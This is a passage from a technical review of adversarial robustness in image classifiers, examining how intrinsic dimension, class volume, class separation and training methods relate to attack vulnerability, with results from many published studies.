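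Kiani and colleagues constructed a curve that winds past exponentially many corners of the d-dimensional cube of pixel values, so points on the curve look almost like random lists of zeros and ones. Each point's label depends on whether a hidden subset of its coordinates contains an odd or even number of ones. A network with one hidden layer can compute this rule, but an approximate average over the data reveals almost nothing about which coordinates belong to the subset.

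The theorem applies to algorithms that learn only from such approximate averages, a standard model for gradient-based methods. If the reach grows more slowly than √d, the number of averages required can be exponential in a power of d. Kiani and colleagues proved a similar result for other algorithms, under assumptions from cryptography. The difficulty is computational, since these networks have few enough weights that a moderate number of examples would identify a good one, given unlimited time to search.

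Limiting the surface's volume removes the difficulty. If the dimension is fixed and the volume grows no faster than a power of d, the number of examples usually needed to cover the surface also grows no faster than a power of d. An algorithm can then copy the value at the nearest example. The volume is guaranteed to be small enough if the reach grows faster than √d, because √d is the length of the cube's diagonal and such a surface has no room to wind back and forth. The case where the reach grows at the same rate as √d is open.

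On a ten-dimensional sphere, networks reached a low test error with 1,000 training examples at every ambient dimension tested. On the winding curve, with a reach of 0.5, they learned only when the ambient dimension was small, even though they received fresh examples at every training step. A higher ambient dimension gives this curve more corners to pass through, which differs from the case of the resized dog pictures.

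Photographs are easier to learn than this curve, because networks learn to classify them. But the theorem shows that dimension alone cannot explain why. The volume and reach of the surface also matter, as does how the labels vary along it.

### Dimension and the data needed for robustness

No published experiment appears to have varied the intrinsic dimension of images and measured how many examples a classifier needs to reach a given robust accuracy. Konz and Mazurowski attacked their networks but compared the damage with label sharpness instead of dimension. The correlation between damage and label sharpness ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across their six networks for perturbations of 2/255 per pixel value.

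Results for ordinary accuracy are a poor substitute for results on robust accuracy, because in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, only robust learning needs more examples as the dimension rises. Xiong and colleagues found several other theoretical papers, each with its own setting, in which robust sample complexity also grows with dimension.

The closest controlled experiment uses lists of random numbers instead of images. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) drew every coordinate uniformly between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. They trained five-layer networks to over 99% accuracy, then searched near correctly classified points for misclassified points still within the same class's range. They found one near almost every point until the training set was very large. Raising the dimension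 from 20 to 100 multiplied the number of examples needed for robustness by almost 100, and at 500 dimensions, 10 million examples were not enough.

Madan and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but the figures are also compatible with cubic growth in the dimension, which would multiply the requirement by another factor of 125 between 100 and 500 dimensions. Intrinsic and ambient dimension are equal in these data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

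The networks needed many more examples than the smallest number that would be enough for some other method. With 20 or more dimensions, the classes are so far apart that a nearest-neighbour classifier given one example of each class would almost always label every possible point of both classes correctly. The networks' need for so many examples must therefore come from how they learn. In one test with 20 dimensions, retraining a robust network from new starting weights raised the share of points with a nearby error from about 14% to 99%.

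In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured how robustness on images changes with the amount of data and, separately, with the number of directions in which CIFAR-10 images can vary. Their robust networks limit how fast the output can change with the input, so one can certify that no perturbation up to a given size, here an ℓ2 length of 36/255 (about 0.14), changes the predicted label. They sorted the 3,072 perpendicular directions by how much the images vary along them, then trained networks on images that kept only some of these directions.

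| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary accuracy, standard network | Certified robust accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Dropping the five sixths of directions with the least variation barely changed certified accuracy, so those directions neither helped nor harmed these networks much. Keeping only 16 directions halved certified accuracy, because lowering the dimension also removed information about the class. A standard network could still reach 85% ordinary accuracy from directions 513 to 3,072 alone, which contain about 2% of the variance. Ordinary learning can therefore use patterns too faint to support robust classification, which is one reason it may need fewer examples.

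All the networks in the table were trained on the same number of images, so these results do not give the robust sample complexity at each dimension. When Prach and Lampert varied the number of training images, each doubling raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 percentage points. They suggest that dimension may explain this steady gain, because when k is large, each doubling of n reduces the distance to the nearest training image by a nearly constant amount. They estimated k at about 28 from the distances between CIFAR-10 images, so a doubling brings the nearest image about 2.4% closer.

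If certified accuracy improves in proportion to this reduction, datasets of lower dimension should gain more from each doubling. Prach and Lampert also measured the gains on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but did not compare them with estimates of dimension. Such a comparison would still not separate the effect of dimension from that of other differences between the datasets. Repeating the experiment on generated images of dogs, but with adversarial training, would be a more direct test.

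They also calculated that a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10^31 images to bring neighbours within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Networks need far fewer to become usefully robust. After training on 50,000 images, theirs had certified robustness on 62% of test images. The number of images needed to cover the data manifold is therefore a poor guide to how many a network needs.

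## Measurements of the volume and separation of image classes

Intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which images vary but doesn't measure how far they vary along them. The volume of a class depends on both, and in some theorems that volume determines whether a robust classifier can exist. The distance between classes also matters, because two classes can occupy the same small region. Researchers have estimated volume and distance for image datasets, though neither is easy to measure from a finite number of images.

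### When classes fill pixel space

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) derives its impossibility result for spread-out classes from an isoperimetric inequality, which sets a minimum on how much a region grows when one adds every point within a distance ε of it. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube of pixel values to some class, then the region with other labels, expanded by an ℓ2 distance of ε, covers all but at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.

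An image of the class is safe only if it lies in the small remainder, so the share of safe images is at most U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest probability density of the class. The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified as a typing error. They took the correct form from the proof.

This bound easily becomes vacuous. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, it guarantees adversarial examples for at least 85% of a class that covers the cube evenly (U = 1), but it falls below zero once U exceeds about 7. If three of the 3,072 pixel values never exceed 0.5 in a class, the class fits into an eighth of the cube, so U is at least 8 and the theorem guarantees nothing. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the bound is below zero even when U is 1.

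Images on a low-dimensional surface have no volume, which makes U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues anticipated this objection and suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel value, which gives the images a positive volume so that the theorem applies. That volume may still be far too small for the theorem to be useful. With noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, U can be as high as (255/16)^3,072 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 52, which is close to the distance of 55 between opposite corners of the cube.

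Pal and colleagues constructed a case in which a class is safe although its bound is empty, but an empty bound does not itself show safety. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a pole on a high-dimensional sphere, with a density that rises without limit towards the pole, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. U is infinite for the first class, and a hyperplane that cuts off the region around the pole separates the two classes. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only the tenth of the first class nearest the hyperplane across it.

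U also depends entirely on the densest images of a class, however rare they are. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) estimated image densities with GANs and found them very uneven. The densest MNIST images were all 1s, even when the training set contained no 1s, and a GAN trained on CIFAR gave MNIST 1s a higher density than most CIFAR images. These densities are measured along the surface of generated images, so they do not give a value for U.

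*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that greyscale photographs in 64×64 ImageNet form a separate group with much higher density than colour photographs. Exactly greyscale images repeat each value in all three colour channels, so they have no volume in the space of colour images. If they make up any fixed share of a class, the class's U is infinite, even if all the other images are widely spread. One could exclude the greyscale images and apply the theorem to the rest.

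*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves another impossibility result, which doesn't require classes to have volume. It assumes that a smooth generator turns Gaussian latent variables into images. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of the latent distribution, at most 2.3% of all images can have that label and lie more than 2 latent units from every other label. If the generator stretches latent distances by at most a factor L, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 2L is enough to change the label of the other images in that class. This perturbation is small if L is 0.1 but very large if L is 10, so scale matters here, as it does in the model of Javanmard and Mehrabi. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) criticized several of these theoretical papers for including no experiments to check whether their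 assumptions hold for real datasets.

### Boxes around image classes

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption of Shafahi and colleagues. They shrank large images so that each dataset showed the same content at every resolution. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

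For each class, they found the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then measured the range of the images along each direction and multiplied the d ranges to get the volume of a box that contains the whole class. The volume-decay rate is

λ = −ln(volume) / d,

so e^(−λ) is the typical side of the box, in the sense of a geometric mean. The table gives the average rate over the classes and the rate for a box around the whole dataset.

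| Dataset | Box around | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | One class, average | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed | Whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | One class, average | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30 | Whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | One class, average | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB | Whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

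For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96. Since λ rises with resolution, the volume falls faster than exponentially in d. At these rates the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is useless, because it stays below zero until the mean squared change per pixel value reaches about λ/π, which is 0.25 for λ = 0.80. A change of that size can turn any image uniformly grey.

The rates are much less reliable than two decimal places suggest. A 96-pixel image has 27,648 values, and a box around fewer images than that has zero volume. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. The other two datasets needed 60 and 36 versions per image. The 300 originals span at most 299 directions around their average, so without the altered versions the box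 would have no width in the other 27,349. Its volume therefore depends heavily on which alterations the researchers chose. They describe the alterations as a numerical device and not as a faithful sample of the class.

With 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, some fitted components will by chance show almost no variation, which also makes the box too thin. For independent Gaussian data, this effect adds about 0.39 to λ at 96 pixels and only 0.03 at 32 pixels, so it could account for about a sixth of the rise on VegSeed. The effect is probably larger for altered copies of the same photograph, because they are not independent. The box may also be too large, since images may leave most of it empty and the smallest region containing the class may be much smaller.

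Image classes are still very likely to be localized, meaning that their volume shrinks exponentially with d. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which alone confines images of any class to a small part of the cube. For ResynthDB at 96 pixels, the typical side of a class's box is 79% as long as that of the box around the whole dataset, and at 32 pixels it is 90%. Most of the measured localization therefore comes from what all the images have in common and does little to distinguish the generators.

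Localization is also an easy test to pass. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier requires it, but the required rate is only 0.018 at the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. Rates of 0.8 or more meet this requirement but don't show that a robust classifier exists.

### Resolution and the size of an attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured how easily attacks fool trained networks at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet) and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on pictures with captions. They trained each one without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input and with a denoiser. Repeating this at each resolution on three datasets gave 192 networks. The attack changed each correctly classified image step by step until the network's label for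 it changed. Their measure, MSE90, is the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool a network on 90% of these images.

MSE90 fell as resolution rose. From 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE90 of the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows.

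This conclusion depends on how the perturbation is measured. Its ℓ2 length is the square root of the product of d and the mean squared change. As images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, d grows 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, so the ℓ2 length also grows unless MSE90 falls by more than a factor of 39.

| Dataset | Network | MSE90 at 64 pixels | MSE90 at 400 pixels | ℓ2 length at 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 |
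|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | CLIP, no defence | 1.74 × 10^−6 | 1.73 × 10^−7 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| VegSeed | Most robust | 6.67 × 10^−4 | 4.32 × 10^−5 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | CLIP, no defence | 3.99 × 10^−6 | 6.12 × 10^−7 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Food-30 | Most robust | 3.16 × 10^−4 | 5.68 × 10^−5 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 × 10^−6 | 5.26 × 10^−8 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB | Most robust | 7.11 × 10^−5 | 3.08 × 10^−6 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

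On VegSeed and Food-30, the total change needed to fool the network was larger at 400 pixels than at 64 for every combination of network and defence. On ResynthDB, it was smaller for 7 of the 16 combinations, all with MobileNet or ResNet-50. The generators probably differ in faint, fine-grained traces visible only at high resolution, and a network that relies on such traces is easy to fool. Except on ResynthDB, attacks at the higher resolution were easier per pixel but not in total.

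CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder's input has the same dimension at every resolution in the experiment. The trend for CLIP must therefore come from the resizing, the added detail or the small classifier on top.

Neither measure is right for every theorem. If the density U of a class stayed fixed as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues would allow attacks of a constant ℓ2 length, and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the ℓ2 length needed to fool every possible classifier then grows in proportion to the side of the image, so the mean squared change stays constant. Enlarging images this way from 64 to 400 pixels would multiply the length by 6.25. For CLIP on VegSeed, the length doubled, which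 is between these two cases.

The mean squared change is the better measure for testing whether larger images are inherently harder to classify robustly, because enlarging an image by copying pixels does not affect this measure. By this measure, the data cannot be the cause of the decline. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a classifier for 64-pixel images. Averaging shortens every perturbation at least fourfold, and the smaller image has a sixteenth as many values, so the perturbation's mean squared change cannot increase. The best classifier at 256 pixels is therefore at least as robust per pixel as the best at 64, apart from slight differences between methods of shrinking.

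The decline in the experiments must therefore come from the networks and their training, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle how. Some of it may result from higher accuracy. Networks for larger images usually classified more images correctly before any attack, perhaps by using fine detail that averaging would remove, and MSE90 excludes images that a network already gets wrong.

The MNIST experiments of Shafahi and colleagues support this explanation. Networks trained without adversarial examples were easier to fool on larger copies of the digits. This weakness evidently came from the training, because with adversarial training the perturbation needed to fool the networks roughly doubled when image width increased from 28 to 56 pixels, and again from 56 to 112, as the theorem for copied pixels predicts.

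Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56×56-pixel MNIST images (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). They found networks far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to a lower U, reasoning that photographs are more varied than digits and so fill more of the cube. But they did not measure U, and direct estimates of how CIFAR-10 images are spread give little support to this explanation.

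### How far errors must spread

Nearly every classifier makes some errors on unaltered images. If it errs on, say, 5% of them, and most images lie close to any region that holds 5% of the images, then an attacker can push most images into the region where the classifier errs. This property, called concentration of measure, depends on how the images are spread, not on the volume of pixel space they occupy. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated it from datasets by searching for a region that contains a given share of the images and that as few other images as possible can reach within the perturbation budget.

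For ℓ∞ budgets, they covered the densest clusters of images with rectangular boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) instead used regions on one side of a flat boundary. The best boundary cuts across a direction along which images vary a lot but small changes to each pixel have little effect. For example, the region could contain the brightest 5% of images. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only images just below the cut-off are at risk.

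| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Approximate share in the error region | Share within reach, boxes | Share within reach, flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.17% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

The shares within reach include the error region. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration therefore allows a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, compared with 73.71% for the best network on RobustBench. The real limit from concentration could be higher, because a wider search might find a region with a smaller share within reach. Prescott and colleagues tested their method on Gaussian data for which the correct answer is 25.95%. Their method gave 26.37%, while the boxes gave 89.75%.

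ℓ2 attacks are similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region with 5.14% of CIFAR-10 images that grows to only 5.83% at a budget of 0.49. They also matched the error rate of a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 52.96% under attack. Even their looser box method found a region of about that size that grows to only 29.21%.

These estimates rule out one explanation for the weakness of current networks, but they rely on the strong assumption that the classifier is right about every image outside the error region, including altered ones. They also depend on an unusual definition of error, under which an attack succeeds only if the prediction is wrong for the altered image's own true label. A perfect classifier would count as perfectly robust under this definition even if two classes touched, so the estimates provide no information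 about the distance between classes.

Trained classifiers tend to err on images with uncertain labels, so their errors are also not distributed like the brightest images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to regions whose images have uncertain labels. This restriction lowered the estimated limits on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in every setting tested.

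A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn. Prach and Lampert proved that, for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class distributions on which every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing. Every distribution in the family has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple algorithm finds a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy.

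### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation between classes directly in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, labelling each point by the nearest class is perfectly robust, as in the model of Li and colleagues. For each training image, Yang and colleagues found the training image with a different label that was closest in the ℓ∞ norm, then repeated this search of the training set for each test image. The table shows the smallest distances. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

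| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, though some of the budgets, which are the ones Yang and colleagues used, are small. The MNIST images would still be far enough apart at the more common budget of 0.3, but not at 0.4, which Prescott and colleagues also tested. The distance for Restricted ImageNet is much more than twice the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two identical pictures with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet similarly had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

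Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these distances do not prove that the classes themselves are separated. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images came within 0.22 of a training image from another class, so probably fewer than about 0.03% of new images would. But this estimate covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, and a class includes every photograph that someone could have taken of a cat or a truck.

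High-dimensional samples are so sparse that even overlapping classes would look separated. The distance between the closest two images in a sample of n images shrinks as n^(−2/k), because the number of pairs grows like n² and the chance that a pair is within distance r falls like r^k. If CIFAR-10's classes overlapped and k were 26, halving the distance of 0.212 would take about 8,000 times as many images, and bringing it below 2ε would take over 7 million times as many. The true k is probably higher, which would make overlap even harder to detect.

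The ℓ∞ norm adds to the problem because it measures only the largest difference among thousands of pixel values. Two photographs of the same cat will usually differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of those values. If such photographs were labelled by coin toss, images with different labels would still be far apart, but no classifier could predict the labels of new ones. A robust nearest-class rule also requires each new image to be closer to its own class than to the others, and the smallest distance to the wrong class is not enough to show this.

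There is some evidence that CIFAR-10 classes do come within 2ε of each other. In the viewer study by Bartoldson and colleagues, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 made the original label wrong for some images.

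## Robustness of trained classifiers compared with the structure of the data

Photographs of any one class occupy a tiny part of pixel space, but a classifier labels every point, including those that look nothing like a photograph. A slight change to almost any noise image will make an ordinarily trained network assign it to any given class with high confidence. More robust networks are less prone to this error, but the best ones for CIFAR-10 still misclassify about a quarter of attacked test images, even after training that uses a very large amount of computation.

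### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied these inputs in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9.

The sampling procedure for the set for cats starts from a noise image whose pixel values are uniformly random between 0 and 1. It changes the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's probability for "cat", resets any value that leaves that range, and stops once the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this from up to a million noise images gives a cloud of points.

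They estimate the dimension of this cloud with TwoNN, the method based on each point's two nearest neighbours, and with the participation ratio. If λ_i is the variance of the points along the ith principal component, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_d²).

Points that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of k. Unequal variances lower the ratio. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, instead of 3.

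| Network | Ambient dimension | PR, network's inputs | PR, real images | TwoNN, network's inputs | TwoNN, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 | at least 412 | about 22 |
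| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption. Salvatore and colleagues looked for images with a score of at least 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption, and noise scores about 0.25. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

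Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimension by both measures. ImageNet networks showed the same trend in participation ratio. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the recognisable samples were the deer, dog and horse, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network assigns to each class fills so much of pixel space that every image lies close to every class. On this view, networks cannot become fully robust until the dimension of these sets falls to that of natural images.

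### What these dimensions measure

Strictly speaking, these sets have the same dimension for every network, however robust. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if it gives an image a probability above 0.9, it does the same for all sufficiently similar images. Each set therefore extends in all 3,072 directions around each of its points. The TwoNN estimates are consistent with this, since they were still rising at a million samples.

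The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. A box with sides of length 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in the other 3,062 is full-dimensional, but points scattered uniformly through it have a participation ratio of only 10.6.

The comparison with real images is also uneven. People can still recognise a cat when every pixel value changes slightly, so the set of all images that people would call cats is 3,072-dimensional too. Its participation ratio is unknown and could be well above 10, the value for a sample of photographs.

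For standard networks, the participation ratio mostly reflects the noise at the start of the search. Uniform noise varies equally in all d directions, but the variances in a finite sample differ slightly by chance, so the estimate from N samples is about 1/(1/d + 1/N). For a million samples of pure noise, this is about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 image size and 131,000 at ImageNet image size, almost the same as the figures for the standard networks.

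The search therefore hardly changed the spread of the samples. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the distance from the starting noise approached zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios. This confirms that standard networks are easy to fool, but the participation ratio adds little information about the shape of the set.

In the most robust networks, the search travelled an ℓ2 distance of about 24, slightly more than the typical distance between two noise images. The search has to go further when a network resists small changes, and the samples probably pick up patterns typical of the class on the way. This would make them more alike and lower their participation ratio. Low dimension could therefore be a result of robustness instead of its cause, and a correlation across 18 networks cannot show which. A better test would be to train networks to lower the participation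 ratio and see whether robust accuracy rises.

The threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the correlation. Standard networks often give probabilities of 0.95 or more to test images, while robust networks typically give 0.6 to 0.7 even to images they classify correctly. The samples from robust networks are therefore ones that those networks classify with unusually high confidence, which may make them less varied.

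Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a calculation for ellipsoids in pixel space. As an ellipsoid's dimension rises from low values to 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. This explains why higher-dimensional sets are closer to the point. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change possible within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the calculation doesn't explain why the sets are close enough for an ordinary attack to reach.

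Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary overlap with those of real images only slightly more than expected by chance, so a lower participation ratio also does not mean that a network has learned the structure of photographs. The theorems on off-manifold perturbations offer another explanation for such a mismatch, because ordinary training does little to constrain a network's behaviour away from the data.

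Robustness and the dimension of a network's internal features can also rise together. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers both to resist attacks and to match a diffusion model's internal features. They counted how many principal components of its own features a classifier needed to keep 99% of its ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, matching the diffusion model raised this number from 14 to 42, and in a slightly larger network it raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. Adding generated images to adversarial training instead lowered the number from 14 to 11, although generated images improve robustness considerably. These dimensions describe internal features, not pixel space, so they do not contradict the correlation across the 18 networks. They do show that greater robustness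 need not come with fewer dimensions in every space.

### The cost of current robustness

The highest robust accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the work considered here is 74.97%, slightly above the best RobustBench entry. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The other networks in the table are convolutional. All the robust accuracies were measured under AutoAttack.

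| Source of figures | Network | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
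| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The networks and the length of training also differ between rows, so the generated images do not account for the whole increase. Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training a smaller transformer for the same length of time on different mixtures of real and generated images. Under an attack weaker than AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 56.85% with only real images, 73.56% with only generated images and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 77.16% with only real images to 94.41% with only generated ones, so for this kind of network the generated images help with learning in general as well as with robustness.

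These gains required more computation but no new photographs. The diffusion model that produced the 50 million images learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so all the information about real objects still came from those 50,000.

Each step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10^21 arithmetic operations to train their best network on 500 million images, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs, which is also 500 million images if an epoch has the usual 50,000. At the speed they report, this takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

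More computation alone will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need about 10^30 operations to match human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, roughly a billion times as many as they used. That would take 25,000 leading GPUs about 3,000 years.

The human benchmark comes from a small study in which three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. By the study's criteria, 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the original class. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. The human figure assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the figure does not measure how people would do against attacks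 designed to fool them.

Robust networks now lose little ordinary accuracy. The best transformer reaches 95.76%, compared with 94.78% for the standard network on RobustBench, although the best ordinary networks exceed 99%. Robust accuracy is still about 25 percentage points below ordinary accuracy. The gap is smaller for the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where Wu and colleagues report 86.06% robust accuracy and 97.00% ordinary accuracy.

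On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues reached 56.42% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 and 76.30% ordinary accuracy, using 4 million generated images. The same type of network reached 51.77% robust accuracy without those images. A standard ResNet-50 has nearly the same ordinary accuracy, 76.52%, but no robust accuracy. This comparison understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by training for robustness, because ResNet-50 is an older design and the robust network started from DINOv3, an image model already trained on other data.

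The need for so much computation does not refute theorems about the best possible classifier or learning method. Javanmard and Mehrabi's guarantee, for example, is for the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, which training may fail to find even with a lot of computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the number of examples but not the amount of computation.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends greatly on the method. Later methods reached about 75% with the same 50,000 photographs, so the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues discussed in 2018 was not a limit set by the amount of real data. The remaining gap could come from the images or from the methods, and we cannot determine which from accuracy scores alone.

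### Defences that use sparsity

Another way to test the theory is to build sparsity into a classifier and see whether it becomes more robust. The attack must take the defence into account, because many earlier defences that cleaned an image before classifying it seemed to work but failed once attackers adapted to the cleaning step. Diffusion purification, for example, uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations, and Huang and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have exposed weaknesses in its reliance on randomness. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying an image, because they are difficult to test reliably and the tests take a lot of computation.

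Steunou and colleagues compared ordinary principal components with sparse ones, each of which uses only about 5% of the pixels. They reduced MNIST images and greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs to between 100 and 200 components each, then trained a small network on the result.

On MNIST, a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components, while accuracy with sparse components stayed above 95%. At 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones. Sparse components also did better under two multi-step attacks and on the airplane and frog images. Their advantage was small under an attack that could only query the classifier's outputs.

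The sum of a component's absolute weights helps to explain the ℓ∞ results because it limits how far an ℓ∞ attacker can move an image's projection onto that component. For a component of length 1 with equal weights, the sum is 28 if the component uses all 784 MNIST pixels and about 6.2 if it uses 39. The sum does not explain better results under ℓ2 attacks, because a perturbation along any component of length 1 changes the projection by the perturbation's full length, whether or not the component is sparse.

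The multi-step attacks had full access to the classifier, including the projection, which is linear and so does not hide useful gradients. But Steunou and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or compare their method with adversarial training. Marzi and colleagues' estimate that a filter reduces damage in proportion to K/d requires sparse images. Steunou and colleagues' result is not evidence that images are sparse, because it concerns the sparsity of the components' weights.

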